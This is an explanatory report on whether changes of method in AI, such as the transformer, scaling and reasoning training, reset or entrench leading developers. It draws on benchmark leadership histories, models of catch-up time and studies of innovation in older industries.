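# Whether paradigm shifts reset AI leadership or entrench incumbent developers

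## What a paradigm shift in AI is and what it could do to a lead

A paradigm shift in AI is a change in the architecture or training method of leading AI systems that opens a new path of improvement. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend years and many billions of dollars on the current method, so a change of method could end the leader's advantage or strengthen it.

Two recent discoveries affected AI leadership differently. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, built its GPT models on that design and took the lead when it launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, leaving Google to catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through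 long chains of steps before they answer. Several rivals had reasoning models within months, some of which took several times less computation to train, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry.

### How developers build a leading model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture determines how those numbers combine with the input. In a transformer, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the model computes for each token how much weight to give each earlier one. Older recurrent networks read text one token at a time, but a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits large numbers of chips running in parallel.

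The next stage is pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous body of text and code and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Engineers track progress by the loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*) over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI publishes this loss as log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it.

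Reinforcement learning is one of those techniques. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, many times. A checking program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a correct solution in advance, as long as the program or judge can recognise one.

Before committing to a final training run, a developer tests many variations at a smaller scale to find which work and whether they keep working as the model grows. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute AI developers pay for goes to such experiments.

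Compute means the chips a developer uses to build and run its models, and the amount of calculation done on them. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released four months after o1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their guess for o1, which they call speculative, is ten times higher. A developer that gets the same result from a third of the calculation gains as much as if it had tripled its chips. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method.

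*The Warring States Period*, a 2026 essay written for investors, counts ten developers working at the largest scale. Five are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The count leaves out Alibaba and Baidu, which also train large models. The ten developers' resources differ greatly. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's figures.

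The leading developers are close in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November on an index that combines many tests of ability, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter post *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic were level at about 174 on Epoch AI's index. These three companies are the clearest incumbents, developers at or near the frontier with large compute, staff and revenue. The others on the list are followers for now. Below them are many entrants, which are newly founded or new to frontier AI, and many of them exist because their founders expect the method to change.

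### Telling a shift from a refinement

Developers improve their methods all the time, so the term "paradigm shift" is useful only if it excludes some improvements. A workable test is whether a change gives developers a new quantity they can keep increasing for further gains, and whether developers who ignore it fall behind.

Suppose one developer has ten units of compute and another has one, and both adopt a trick that triples efficiency. They now have thirty and three units of effective compute. Both have better models, but the ratio is still ten to one and the trick yields no further gains, so it is a refinement. A paradigm shift changes the relation between effort and ability, either because a new kind of effort starts to improve models or because the efficiency gain keeps growing with scale. The transformer qualifies for the second reason, since its efficiency advantage grows with training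 compute, as Epoch AI points out.

Reasoning models are a clear example of a paradigm shift. They gave developers two new quantities to increase, the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of time a model works on a question before answering. OpenAI's figures for its own models since GPT-3.5 suggest how much this mattered. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that the log-perplexity of those models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by only about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. The models still improved a great deal over that period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining and from the move to reasoning.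 He notes that GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025 without reasoning training, scores about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later and is far more capable.

These measurements come from one company and a small sample. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes OpenAI made to its models after pretraining. Still, a flat loss alongside rapidly improving models is what we would expect if the gains came from a new method.

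Epoch AI's table of record-setting models offers some evidence on the second part of the test. All eight models that set a new high on its index between June 2025 and April 2026 are labeled "reasoning". But every leading developer had adopted the method by then, so the table can't show how one would have done without it.

A paradigm shift need not make the previous method worthless. The transformer largely replaced recurrent networks in language modelling, but reasoning training builds on pretraining, so a developer that is good at pretraining can still use that strength. Pretraining has also continued to improve. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than before.

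Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a good engineering improvement but clearly not a paradigm shift. A transformer keeps data about every earlier token in memory as it writes, and DeepSeek's method compresses that data so that long texts take less memory. The model still learns the same thing from the same text, and once the memory is saved, developers have nothing further to scale up. Developers could also skip it without much harm. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, used an older memory-saving method and ranked among the best open models of 2025.

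Mixture-of-experts models are harder to classify. Such a model divides part of each layer into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing step sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has about 670 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time. The argument for calling this a shift is that most large developers adopted the design. Meta's Llama 3.1, a conventional model, competed well in 2024, but Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 the following year, which suggests that keeping the conventional design was becoming a disadvantage.

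Mixture-of-experts seems better counted as a large refinement, because it keeps the same training objective and data and changes the compute needed for a given result. If the saving grew steadily with scale, mixture-of-experts would resemble the transformer and would count as a paradigm shift. Some methods will be borderline, and applying the test consistently matters more than settling every case.

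The test works best in hindsight. In 2026, a number of well-known researchers are betting on world models, which learn how a physical environment behaves and responds to action, whereas language models learn patterns in text. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, that one of these researchers, Yann LeCun, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. World models aim at a new path of improvement, but nobody can yet observe whether developers who ignore them will fall behind.

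### Who discovers, who leads, and who leads after copying

People who disagree about whether a shift helps or hurts the leader are often answering different questions. They may be asking who develops the new method first, who leads just afterwards, while few developers have a working version, or who leads once others have copied it. Google developed the transformer first, but OpenAI got the most out of it early on. OpenAI both developed reasoning models first and led just afterwards, and others began copying them almost at once.

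In this report, a paradigm shift resets AI leadership if a developer's rank before the shift does little to predict its rank after others have copied the new method. A shift entrenches leadership if the developers who were ahead before it are at least as far ahead once the method has spread. Suppose developer A is twelve months ahead of developer B when a new method appears. If A is twelve or fifteen months ahead after both have mastered it, the shift has entrenched A's lead. If B is now as likely as A to be in front, the shift has reset the race. If A is four months ahead, it has kept its rank but lost most of its lead, which is neither a reset nor entrenchment.

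Copying a method takes longer than understanding it. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's innovation on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved on. A ranking made before those runs finish mostly reflects who started first.

A new leader after a paradigm shift is weak evidence that the shift caused the change, because the top places also change hands in ordinary times. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index on 23 October 2026. Within weeks, Gemini 4 Carbon was leading Artificial Analysis' index, until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

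Any claim that a paradigm shift reset or entrenched AI leadership also has to name the developers it compares. If OpenAI and Anthropic swap places after a new method spreads while MiniMax remains as far behind both as it was, the order among the leaders has changed but their distance from the followers has not. An observer could reasonably call that either a reset or entrenchment.

### The two opposed views

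Those who expect a reset hold that a leader's advantages mostly depend on the current method. Its data, trained staff, tuned software and customers' habits all fit that method, so they lose much of their value when a better one arrives, and they can do damage if the leader mistakes them for strengths. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse* finds this in the smartphone era, which Microsoft and Nokia lost partly because each believed its earlier dominance was an advantage. A small team with the right idea has no old method to protect, and investors have bet on this possibility. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 young research companies, founded over two years, that raised a combined $23 billion.

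Those who expect entrenchment answer that every method so far has needed compute, and the incumbents have most of it. They can run more experiments, so they are more likely to find the next method. If somebody else finds it, the incumbents can copy it in months and run it at a scale the discoverer cannot match, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build. Epoch AI holds much of this view. It notes that transformer-based language models, the laws that describe how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. It doubts that cleverness can make up for a tenfold shortage, though it allows that a breakthrough as large as reasoning might be an exception. It adds that the leaders can put more copies of the best AI systems to work on their own research, which may widen the gap in the next few years.

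*The Warring States Period* combines parts of both. Its author had expected the returns to concentrate in OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other incumbents. By mid-2026 the author still believed that capital decides who can compete, but admitted underestimating how quickly leadership could rotate among the developers with enough capital.

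## How a lead is measured and how long leads have lasted

To tell whether a new method reset AI leadership or entrenched it, we need to know how far ahead the leader was before and after. A lead can be measured in three ways. The capability gap is the difference between two developers' best systems on some scale of ability. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

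In July 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its capability gap was about five points, measured against the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The first model to pass 157.3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Moonshot's calendar lag was a little over four months. Its catch-up time is unknown because the leading developers kept improving.

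Epoch AI builds this index by fitting one scale to results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

A follower's gap in points can grow while its lag in time shrinks. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 points a year with models that lacked reasoning training, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. A follower 6 points behind was a year behind at the old pace, but a follower 8 points behind is about seven months behind at the new one.

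### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once overlooked this difference and later corrected himself. In 2019 he argued that one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI progress were spread over several years. He started from the industrial era, when a 30-year technological lead was plausibly enough for one power to dominate the others. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and Kokotajlo thought a leader could hold one for a few years by keeping its discoveries private.

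In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew the argument and wrote that he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with one measured in time.

Suppose a leader has 50 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, the leader is six months ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 50 ideas put the leader only about 18 days ahead, and it would need 500 to be six months ahead.

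Kokotajlo works through two cases, using a simple model in which a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. In the first case, every project keeps all its ideas private. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader has 200 ideas when the follower has 100. A year later they have 400 and 200. The leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 200, but the leader is still one year ahead.

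In the second case, the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose the leader starts 50 ideas ahead and general progress has sped up tenfold, so that the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public. The follower gains the same 900 and finds 90 of its own. After a year the leader is 60 ideas ahead, but the follower, gaining 990 a year, could gain 60 ideas in about 22 days. Before the speedup, gaining the original 50 took six months.

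The leader's time advantage therefore depends heavily on how much of the field's progress it produces itself. If a new method speeds up the whole field and most of the new ideas are public, the advantage shrinks even if the leader makes no mistakes and its rivals do nothing special. The advantage can survive the acceleration if the leader produces most of the progress and keeps it private. Kokotajlo thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage, but he gives no calculation for that figure.

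One reader of Kokotajlo's post asked whether the power to dominate rivals might depend on the lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking time lead would matter less. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". Another reader suggested that research would speed up more than spying and leaks, so a leader could build up private ideas faster than others could steal them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure that it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the time lead.

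### A leader that stops

Copying also affects how long a leader would stay ahead if it stopped work. The economist Li Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this time can be much longer than the calendar lag. His paper is about rival countries that agree to pause AI development, but the mathematics applies equally well to companies.

The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways. Its own research adds *a* units of capability a month. Copying closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, so the follower copies quickly when it is far behind and slowly when it is close. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. The gap reaches zero after

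*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

The ratio *u* compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace until then was also moving at *a* + *δG* a month, so its calendar lag was *L* = *G* / (*a* + *δG*). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

*T* / *L* = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

This is always greater than 1, and it rises as copying becomes more important.

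In Gan's main example, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, a ratio of 2. That ratio requires *u* to be about 3.9, which means copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops. If the follower's own research adds one unit a month, copying initially adds another 3.9 and the gap is about 29 units. The follower would close that gap in six months at its initial speed, but it slows as the gap shrinks. After six months about 9 units remain and copying adds only 1.2 a month, so closing the rest takes another six months.

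The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are not measurements, so neither is the 80%. With the same catch-up time, Gan's formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries. If that lead is measured as calendar lag, Gan's example suggests that a leader could stop for longer than that without losing first place, though it would lose most of its lead.

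The catch-up time also depends on the follower's compute. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader and keeps the lag at six months, the catch-up time drops from 12 months to 4.4. The catch-up time can be shorter than the lag because the follower now has more chips than the leader had at the same level and can also copy the leader.

The three measures diverge completely if both sides halt all research and copying that would make their systems more capable, while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. After two years, the capability gap is unchanged. The calendar lag has risen from six months to 30, because two more years have passed since the leader reached the follower's level. The catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.7, because a follower that resumed work would have many more chips.

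### How long models and developers have stayed in front

In July 2026, Epoch AI listed every model that had beaten all earlier ones on its index when it came out, and counted the days until the next such model. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, 98 days from December 2024. Seventeen models led after GPT-4, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

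The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times. The top model did change 17 times, but OpenAI often replaced its own model. Epoch AI's later version of the scores, with data up to 1 September 2026, can be used to work out how long each developer led.

| Developer in front | Model that took the lead | Date | Weeks in front |
|---|---|---|---|
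| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 50 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 12 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 29 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 31 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 26 |
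| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 or more |

The later scores also show 17 changes of leading model after GPT-4, but only nine changes of leading developer. OpenAI led for about 86% of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Since reasoning models arrived, its leads have lasted six or seven months each, and Google's two interruptions lasted less than four weeks. The seven-week median alone therefore makes leadership look far less stable than it has been.

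The exact dates are uncertain because Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader however small its advantage in estimated score. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in the lead by scoring about 0.3 points higher, but the uncertainty in each score is several points. If we ignored that difference, OpenAI's first lead would have lasted 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores also change when Epoch AI adds tests and models. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the July data and slightly behind it in September. The index has no scores for models released before 2023, so there may have been longer leads before GPT-4, though Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely.

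GPT-4's year in the lead is also the closest the record comes to a case where the leader stopped improving. OpenAI released no higher-scoring model until April 2024, so its rivals were chasing a fixed target. In May 2023 the best rival model, Google's PaLM 2, was about 11 points behind. By August an Anthropic model was within about 5 points, but closing the remaining gap took until the end of February 2024. Gan's model predicts this pattern of fast progress followed by slow progress, but this is weak evidence for it because the 2023 scores are especially uncertain, different companies made the gains, and scores jump when new models are released.

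### The lag of Chinese and open-weight models

China has some of the strongest followers, and estimates of their lag are more common than estimates for any other group. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date when the leading American model was within one point of it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier over that period was American.

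Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, while the frontier American models are closed. Epoch AI found that the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones closely resembles the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, as expected given that the open-weight and Chinese groups are mostly the same models.

The lag has risen and fallen in 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's index gives a similar figure, since the model scored just below GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. Kimi K3 cut the lag to a little over four months in July. No Chinese model had beaten K3 by the start of September, so the lag had grown to six months. The lag grows by a day each day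 until the follower releases something better, so an estimate made just after a release shows a much smaller lag than one made just before.

The most recent estimates of the lag are longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It projects that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, because the US has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers are making it harder to train models on their outputs.

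Yet the US and China look almost level on another test, LiveBench. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in October that found the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, Tom's Hardware found that the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

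These comparisons were made weeks apart, and Claude Fable 5.2 was a new model by the time of the second. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware. Even without these problems, a percentage gap in benchmark scores is a poor measure of a lead in time. When the best models already score above 80 out of 100, the last few points may be the hardest to gain, and a 3% gap could represent a month of work or a year.

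### What the indices miss

A benchmark index measures how well released models do on tests, and developers can train for those tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can lead it to overestimate some models, and that developers may report only their most flattering results. It tries to limit the effect of selective reporting by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

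The indices also don't measure how quickly a follower could catch up. In August 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost identical scores on Epoch AI's index, about 155.2. Meta has far more compute than DeepSeek, so if Gan's model is roughly right, their catch-up times could differ greatly even though their gaps and calendar lags behind the leader are nearly the same.

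Qian notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, while commentators have continued to describe China as catching up or even winning. Some of them fear that China has a hidden advantage that benchmarks do not capture. Qian thinks many of these worries are ill-informed, because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

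Epoch AI's measure more clearly omits unreleased models, because it dates a lead from the day a model comes out, and the developer may have had the model for months. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1, but did not release o3 until 16 April 2025. In between, Google took first place on the index with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores about 2.4 points lower than o3. Counting from the announcement would shorten o1's lead from 98 days to three and eliminate Google's, although the o3 that OpenAI showed in December may have differed from the version it released.

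The true gap between developers could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one, depending on which developer is holding back more. In the data for its July analysis, Epoch AI lists Google's AI Co-Mathematician system, dated May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score.

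## Changes that make existing skills obsolete and changes that build on them

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a developer's skills and assets will still be useful after AI methods change. Researchers who study innovation in older industries have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and they usually start by separating changes that make existing skills obsolete from changes that build on them.

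### Who introduces each kind of change

The management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson drew this distinction in 1986. A competence-destroying change makes the skills and knowledge of existing firms obsolete, as quartz watches did to the skills of mechanical watchmakers. A competence-enhancing change builds on them. The turbofan, for example, was a major advance in jet engines, but engineers could use what they knew from building earlier jets.

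Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) reports that the three industry histories total 165 years and include eight discontinuities. A discontinuity is an advance so large that no improvement in the scale, efficiency or design of the older technology can make it competitive. Tushman and Anderson identified discontinuities by looking for sharp jumps in performance relative to price.

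*Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* found that new firms introduced the competence-destroying changes and existing firms introduced the competence-enhancing ones. Its data also supported its prediction that more new firms would enter an industry after a competence-destroying change. However, AcaWiki's summary of the paper points out that the airlines had no competence-destroying changes, so the evidence on those changes comes only from cement and minicomputers.

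Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, sorted a larger sample of 46 innovations, from ballpoint pens to optical fibres. Outsiders introduced 23 of the 29 competence-destroying innovations. Established firms introduced 10 of the 17 competence-enhancing ones and outsiders introduced four. The origin of the rest was unclear. Utterback credits established firms with 12 innovations overall but 14 when he splits them by type. The pattern is too strong for this discrepancy to matter much.

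A more serious problem is that researchers labelled these innovations after they knew the outcomes. Knowing that an established firm failed makes it easy to conclude that its skills had become obsolete. Many of the cases also come from studies of famous upheavals, so they probably overstate how often outsiders win.

Utterback found that competence was only one of three conditions that mattered. Outsiders introduced 15 of the 18 innovations that expanded a market, and 15 of the 21 that involved products assembled from parts rather than uniform materials such as glass or steel. Outsiders introduced every innovation whose origin was clear when all three conditions favoured them, and established firms introduced every one when none did. Utterback doubted that the split would be as perfect in a larger, more representative sample. If market expansion does matter, it may have helped OpenAI, because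 ChatGPT brought in many people who had never used a language model.

In a 1990 follow-up, Anderson and Tushman studied what happened after discontinuities in cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Each discontinuity began an "era of ferment" in which firms tried competing designs. Most technical progress in the three industries took place in these eras. Where patents were not a significant factor, firms generally settled on a single standard. The original breakthrough never became that standard, and the standard was always behind the best technology of its time.

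Anderson and Tushman predicted that the era of ferment, when rival designs compete to become the standard, would last longer after a change that made existing skills obsolete. They found that a change's effect on existing skills did influence the length of this era and the type of firm that set the standard. If AI follows this pattern, the developer that discovers a method may not build the version that becomes the standard.

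### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Established firms sometimes fail after changes that look minor. To explain this, Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, separated knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components work together. They called the second kind architectural knowledge. (The word "architecture" here refers to the arrangement of any product's parts, not only to the design of a neural network.)

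Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better motor would be an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning would be a radical one, because it requires compressors and refrigerants that the company knows nothing about. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it has the same blades, motor and controls, but they sit close together in a small housing and affect each other in new ways.

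Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that line up a patterned mask with a silicon wafer and shine light through the mask to make computer chips. The industry went through four architectural innovations, and a different company took the lead each time. Canon had 67% of sales of the second generation of machines, Perkin-Elmer 78% of the third, GCA 55% of the fourth and Nikon 70% of the fifth. No leader won more than 21% of sales in the next generation, though nearly all of them invested heavily in it.

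Kasper Instruments, for example, supplied about half of the market in 1973 for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. It then sold a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, which reduces damage. The mechanism that sets the gap now had to keep the mask exactly parallel to the wafer during exposure, but Kasper's engineers only modified the old mechanism slightly. When customers complained of inaccurate results, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, which had usually been the cause with its older machines. When Canon released a machine with a much better gap mechanism, Kasper's engineers examined it and decided it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

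Henderson and Clark explain that a company builds its architectural knowledge into its habits, such as which teams talk to each other and which problems engineers check first. GCA's engineers worked in groups organised by component, so few were responsible for understanding how Nikon had combined the parts. Staff can follow such habits for years without noticing them, which makes it hard to see when the habits are out of date.

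The transformer partly fits this description. Researchers were already using attention, the weighting of earlier tokens, inside recurrent networks, and the transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence. A team that knew every component could still have been slow to see how much this changed.

### Assets that a new method still requires

To profit from an invention, a firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, customers and distribution. The economist David Teece used the CAT scanner as an example in 1986. EMI invented it, but GE Medical Systems won the market because it already had a strong reputation for quality and service among hospitals.

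Teece distinguished generic assets, which any firm can buy or rent on the open market, from specialised ones, which are tied to a particular kind of product and take a long time to build. Rothaermel and Hill suspected that how incumbents fare after a competence-destroying change depends on which type the new technology requires. Entrants can manage without incumbents if it requires only generic assets, but have to work with them if it requires specialised assets that incumbents own.

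Rothaermel and Hill tested this with data on four industries from 1972 to 1997, each of which had gone through a change that made much of the incumbents' technical knowledge obsolete. Personal computers and electric arc furnaces, which make steel from scrap, required only generic assets. Biotechnology drugs required expertise in clinical trials and large sales forces, and mobile phone companies relied on the existing telephone companies' switching networks.

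The incumbents' returns on equity and on assets followed the predicted pattern. After controlling for economic conditions and industry concentration, Rothaermel and Hill found that the trend in returns turned down for computer makers in 1983 and for steelmakers in 1981. It turned up for drug companies in the mid-1980s and for telephone companies between 1985 and 1988, depending on the measure. After the change, drug companies formed an average of 78 alliances a year and telephone companies 53, while computer and steel companies formed five or six.

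By the end of the study period, established drug companies were selling seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs, though they had developed none of them. They kept about half of the revenue. They did better than before despite losing the lead in discovery, so a firm can profit from a method that others invented.

Rothaermel and Hill also found that research spending raised incumbents' returns more where the new technology required specialised assets, probably because it helped firms judge which partners were worth having. Cash raised returns more where the assets were generic and buying an entrant was often the quickest way to get the new technology. The cash result was weaker because it held for return on equity but mostly not for return on assets.

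Four industries are a small sample, and other events affected each of them. For example, the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, close to when telecom returns began to rise. Rothaermel and Hill also relied on their own judgment, not a measurement, to decide which assets were generic. Their study is reasonable evidence that complementary assets can protect incumbents, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

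### Learning the new skill

Losing an old skill matters less if a firm can easily acquire the new one. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two changes in cancer drugs that made the skills behind chemotherapy equally obsolete. In the move to small-molecule targeted drugs, incumbents could obtain all the new skills and did not fall behind entrants. The move to large-molecule drugs required one skill that incumbents and many entrants could not get, and incumbents fell behind only the entrants that had it.

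For AI, this means we should ask how much of a developer's existing expertise a new method replaces and how quickly the developer could learn the method or hire people who know it. Google published the transformer's design, so developers that had specialised in recurrent networks could start learning it immediately.

Incumbents can also keep the old skill while they add the new one. *Technological discontinuities and the challenge for incumbent firms* (Bergek et al., 2013) calls this creative accumulation, in contrast to the creative destruction that many economists expect from new technology. The drug companies probably did some of this, since they continued to improve their traditional chemical drugs while they sold biotechnology ones. Rothaermel and Hill admit that this may explain part of the rise in returns.

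Utterback gives reasons to doubt that firms can usually keep an old technology while adopting a new one. When a simpler and faster processor design called RISC appeared, Sun Microsystems moved all its workstations to it by 1991. Digital Equipment Corporation kept its popular older line and adopted RISC slowly, and according to one account Utterback quotes, it almost lost the company. But Digital's old and new machines competed with each other, while the chemical and biological drugs mostly did not. Creative accumulation should be easier when the new method builds on the old one, as reasoning training builds on pretraining, than when it replaces the old one, as the transformer replaced recurrent networks.

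### Five kinds of asset under three changes

A new method can affect each of a developer's assets differently. The table covers the transformer, scaling and reasoning training. Scaling means training much larger models on much more text with much more compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. The entries are judgements about a typical established developer at the time.

| Asset | Transformer | Scaling | Reasoning training |
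|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' skills | Partly destroyed: expertise in recurrent networks lost most of its use in language modelling, but general skill at training neural networks did not. | Mixed: engineers who could manage very large training runs gained, and specialists in small models for single tasks lost. | Enhanced: pretraining skills still produce the starting model, and experts in reinforcement learning became more valuable. |
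| Software and training infrastructure | Partly destroyed: developers had to replace code tuned for recurrent networks but could keep their general training tools. | Partly destroyed: software written for a few chips could not train a model spread across thousands. | Mostly preserved: pretraining software still works, but developers must add systems that generate and score many attempts. |
| Data | Enhanced: transformers learn from the same text and make better use of large amounts of it. | Mixed: huge collections of ordinary text gained value, while small sets labelled by hand for one task lost it. | Preserved: text is still necessary for pretraining, but developers also need tasks whose answers they can check. |
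| Chips | Enhanced: transformers make better use of parallel chips than recurrent networks did. | Enhanced: a developer with more chips could now turn them directly into a better model. | Enhanced: the same chips can train reasoning models, and long answers require more of them. |
| Customers | Preserved: people who used a translation service could keep using it after the model behind it changed. | Little effect: few developers sold general language models before, so few had customers to keep or lose. | Enhanced: OpenAI could offer o1 to its existing ChatGPT subscribers on the day it launched. |

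Some of these entries are debatable. Google had long run software across thousands of machines, so scaling probably built on its infrastructure, though it made the software of a typical university laboratory obsolete. The customer row is also uncertain, because customers can give a company a reason to avoid a new method as well as help it sell one.

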